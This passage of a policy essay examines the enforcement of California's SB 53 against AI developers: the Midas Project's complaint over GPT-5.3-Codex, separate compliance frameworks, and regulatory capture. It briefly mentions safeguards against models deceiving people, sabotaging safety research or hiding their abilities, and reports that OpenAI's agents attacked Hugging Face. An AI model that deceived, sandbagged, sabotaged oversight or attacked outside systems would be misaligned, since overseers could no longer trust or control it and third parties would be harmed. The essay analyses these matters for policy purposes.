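A dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex offers better evidence of how a company interprets its own promises when someone tries to enforce them. OpenAI released the model in early February 2026 and treated it as its first to reach the High level in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that within days the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53.

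The accusation concerned a promise in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read the promise as requiring special safeguards to keep any model at this level from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI also said the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card.

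The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks alone. OpenAI admitted it had no definitive test. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading may be sincere. A model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity for sabotage, so requiring both conditions makes some sense. But OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified it before the release, as SB 53 allows.

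If a court accepted a developer's own reading of its unclear promise, every developer would have a reason to write unclearly. A court could instead interpret the ambiguity against OpenAI, as judges often do when a company has drafted a standard contract. Companies would then write more precisely, though some might do so by promising less. Early caution also carries a risk. OpenAI's decision to treat the model as High as a precaution exposed it to the complaint.

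The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In October the office said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with state law more broadly (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. The complaint is an early example of someone using SB 53 to hold a company to its commitments, but it has not shown that the state will do so.

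### One document for the law, another for everything else

The complaint relied on the Preparedness Framework because OpenAI did not publish its separate Frontier Governance Framework until 28 May. OpenAI says the new framework addresses specific regulatory obligations, while the Preparedness Framework also contains "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic makes a similar distinction between its compliance framework and its Responsible Scaling Policy.

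This separation could weaken SB 53 considerably. As the Astra case showed, OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model appears only in the Preparedness Framework, so California might be unable to enforce it. The difference between OpenAI's two documents is better evidence of weaker enforceable promises than Anthropic's policy change is, because both versions of Anthropic's policy were voluntary.

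Still, OpenAI may have separated the documents for reasons other than avoiding enforcement. California and the EU require topics that the Preparedness Framework did not cover, and they define severe harm differently. One document written for both sets of rules is easier for officials to check. A company may also want a separate document for trying out new safeguards before it can guarantee them. And Anthropic separated its documents before the Midas Project complained, so the complaint cannot explain the whole practice.

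Deception law still applies to a promise that a developer moves to a voluntary document. Suppose a developer promises in such a document to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons, then skips the test. California might be unable to show that the developer broke its SB 53 framework, but it could still argue that the developer misled the public. That would be harder to prove, because the state would have to show that the statement was likely to deceive people. The state's case would be even weaker if the developer had called the test a "goal".

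The legislature could reduce the problem with a small change to SB 53 that treats every published commitment about catastrophic risk as part of a company's framework, whatever the document is called. This would stop a company from choosing which of its promises the state can enforce, but companies might also publish fewer of them. The legislature could limit that effect by setting a few duties that companies cannot remove, as the EU has done.

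### Do large companies write the rules to suit themselves?

Critics of company influence worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules, or the agency that enforces them, to serve its own interests. OpenAI gave them an example in August 2026, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against in 2025. A month earlier, its agents had attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development and monitoring of models for serious incidents during training and testing.

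OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A rule that imposed similar costs on everyone would hurt companies that had not yet paid them. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, said this could create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had made a similar point to Newsom in 2025, arguing that large firms could absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups.

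Kimura also thinks that the safeguards may be necessary and that both explanations can be true. His company specialises in AI control systems, so it could gain from rules that require more monitoring. The "moat" would matter most if California extended the new duties to smaller companies, since SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. OpenAI's proposed rule would also address the failure for which the state later sued it, and a company trying only to protect itself might have chosen a different subject.

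Large companies can also influence a law by keeping it close to what they already do. Such a law requires little change from them, and they can seek it without planning to exclude competitors. New York legislators dropped a requirement for outside evaluations after fierce opposition, which is better evidence of industry influence than OpenAI's request. But the legislators may also have had good reasons, such as the shortage of qualified evaluators. The companies also disagreed with each other. Anthropic supported SB 53 while OpenAI lobbied against it, and Meta refused to sign a European code that both of the others accepted.

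On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately called for tighter rules. They pointed to their companies' recent decisions to pause testing and releases that did not meet safety standards, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026). Legislators could now address the decision to pause, a part of company practice that American law has so far left out. To do more than copy the companies' example, they would have to specify who decides when a pause is necessary and what evidence is enough to end it.
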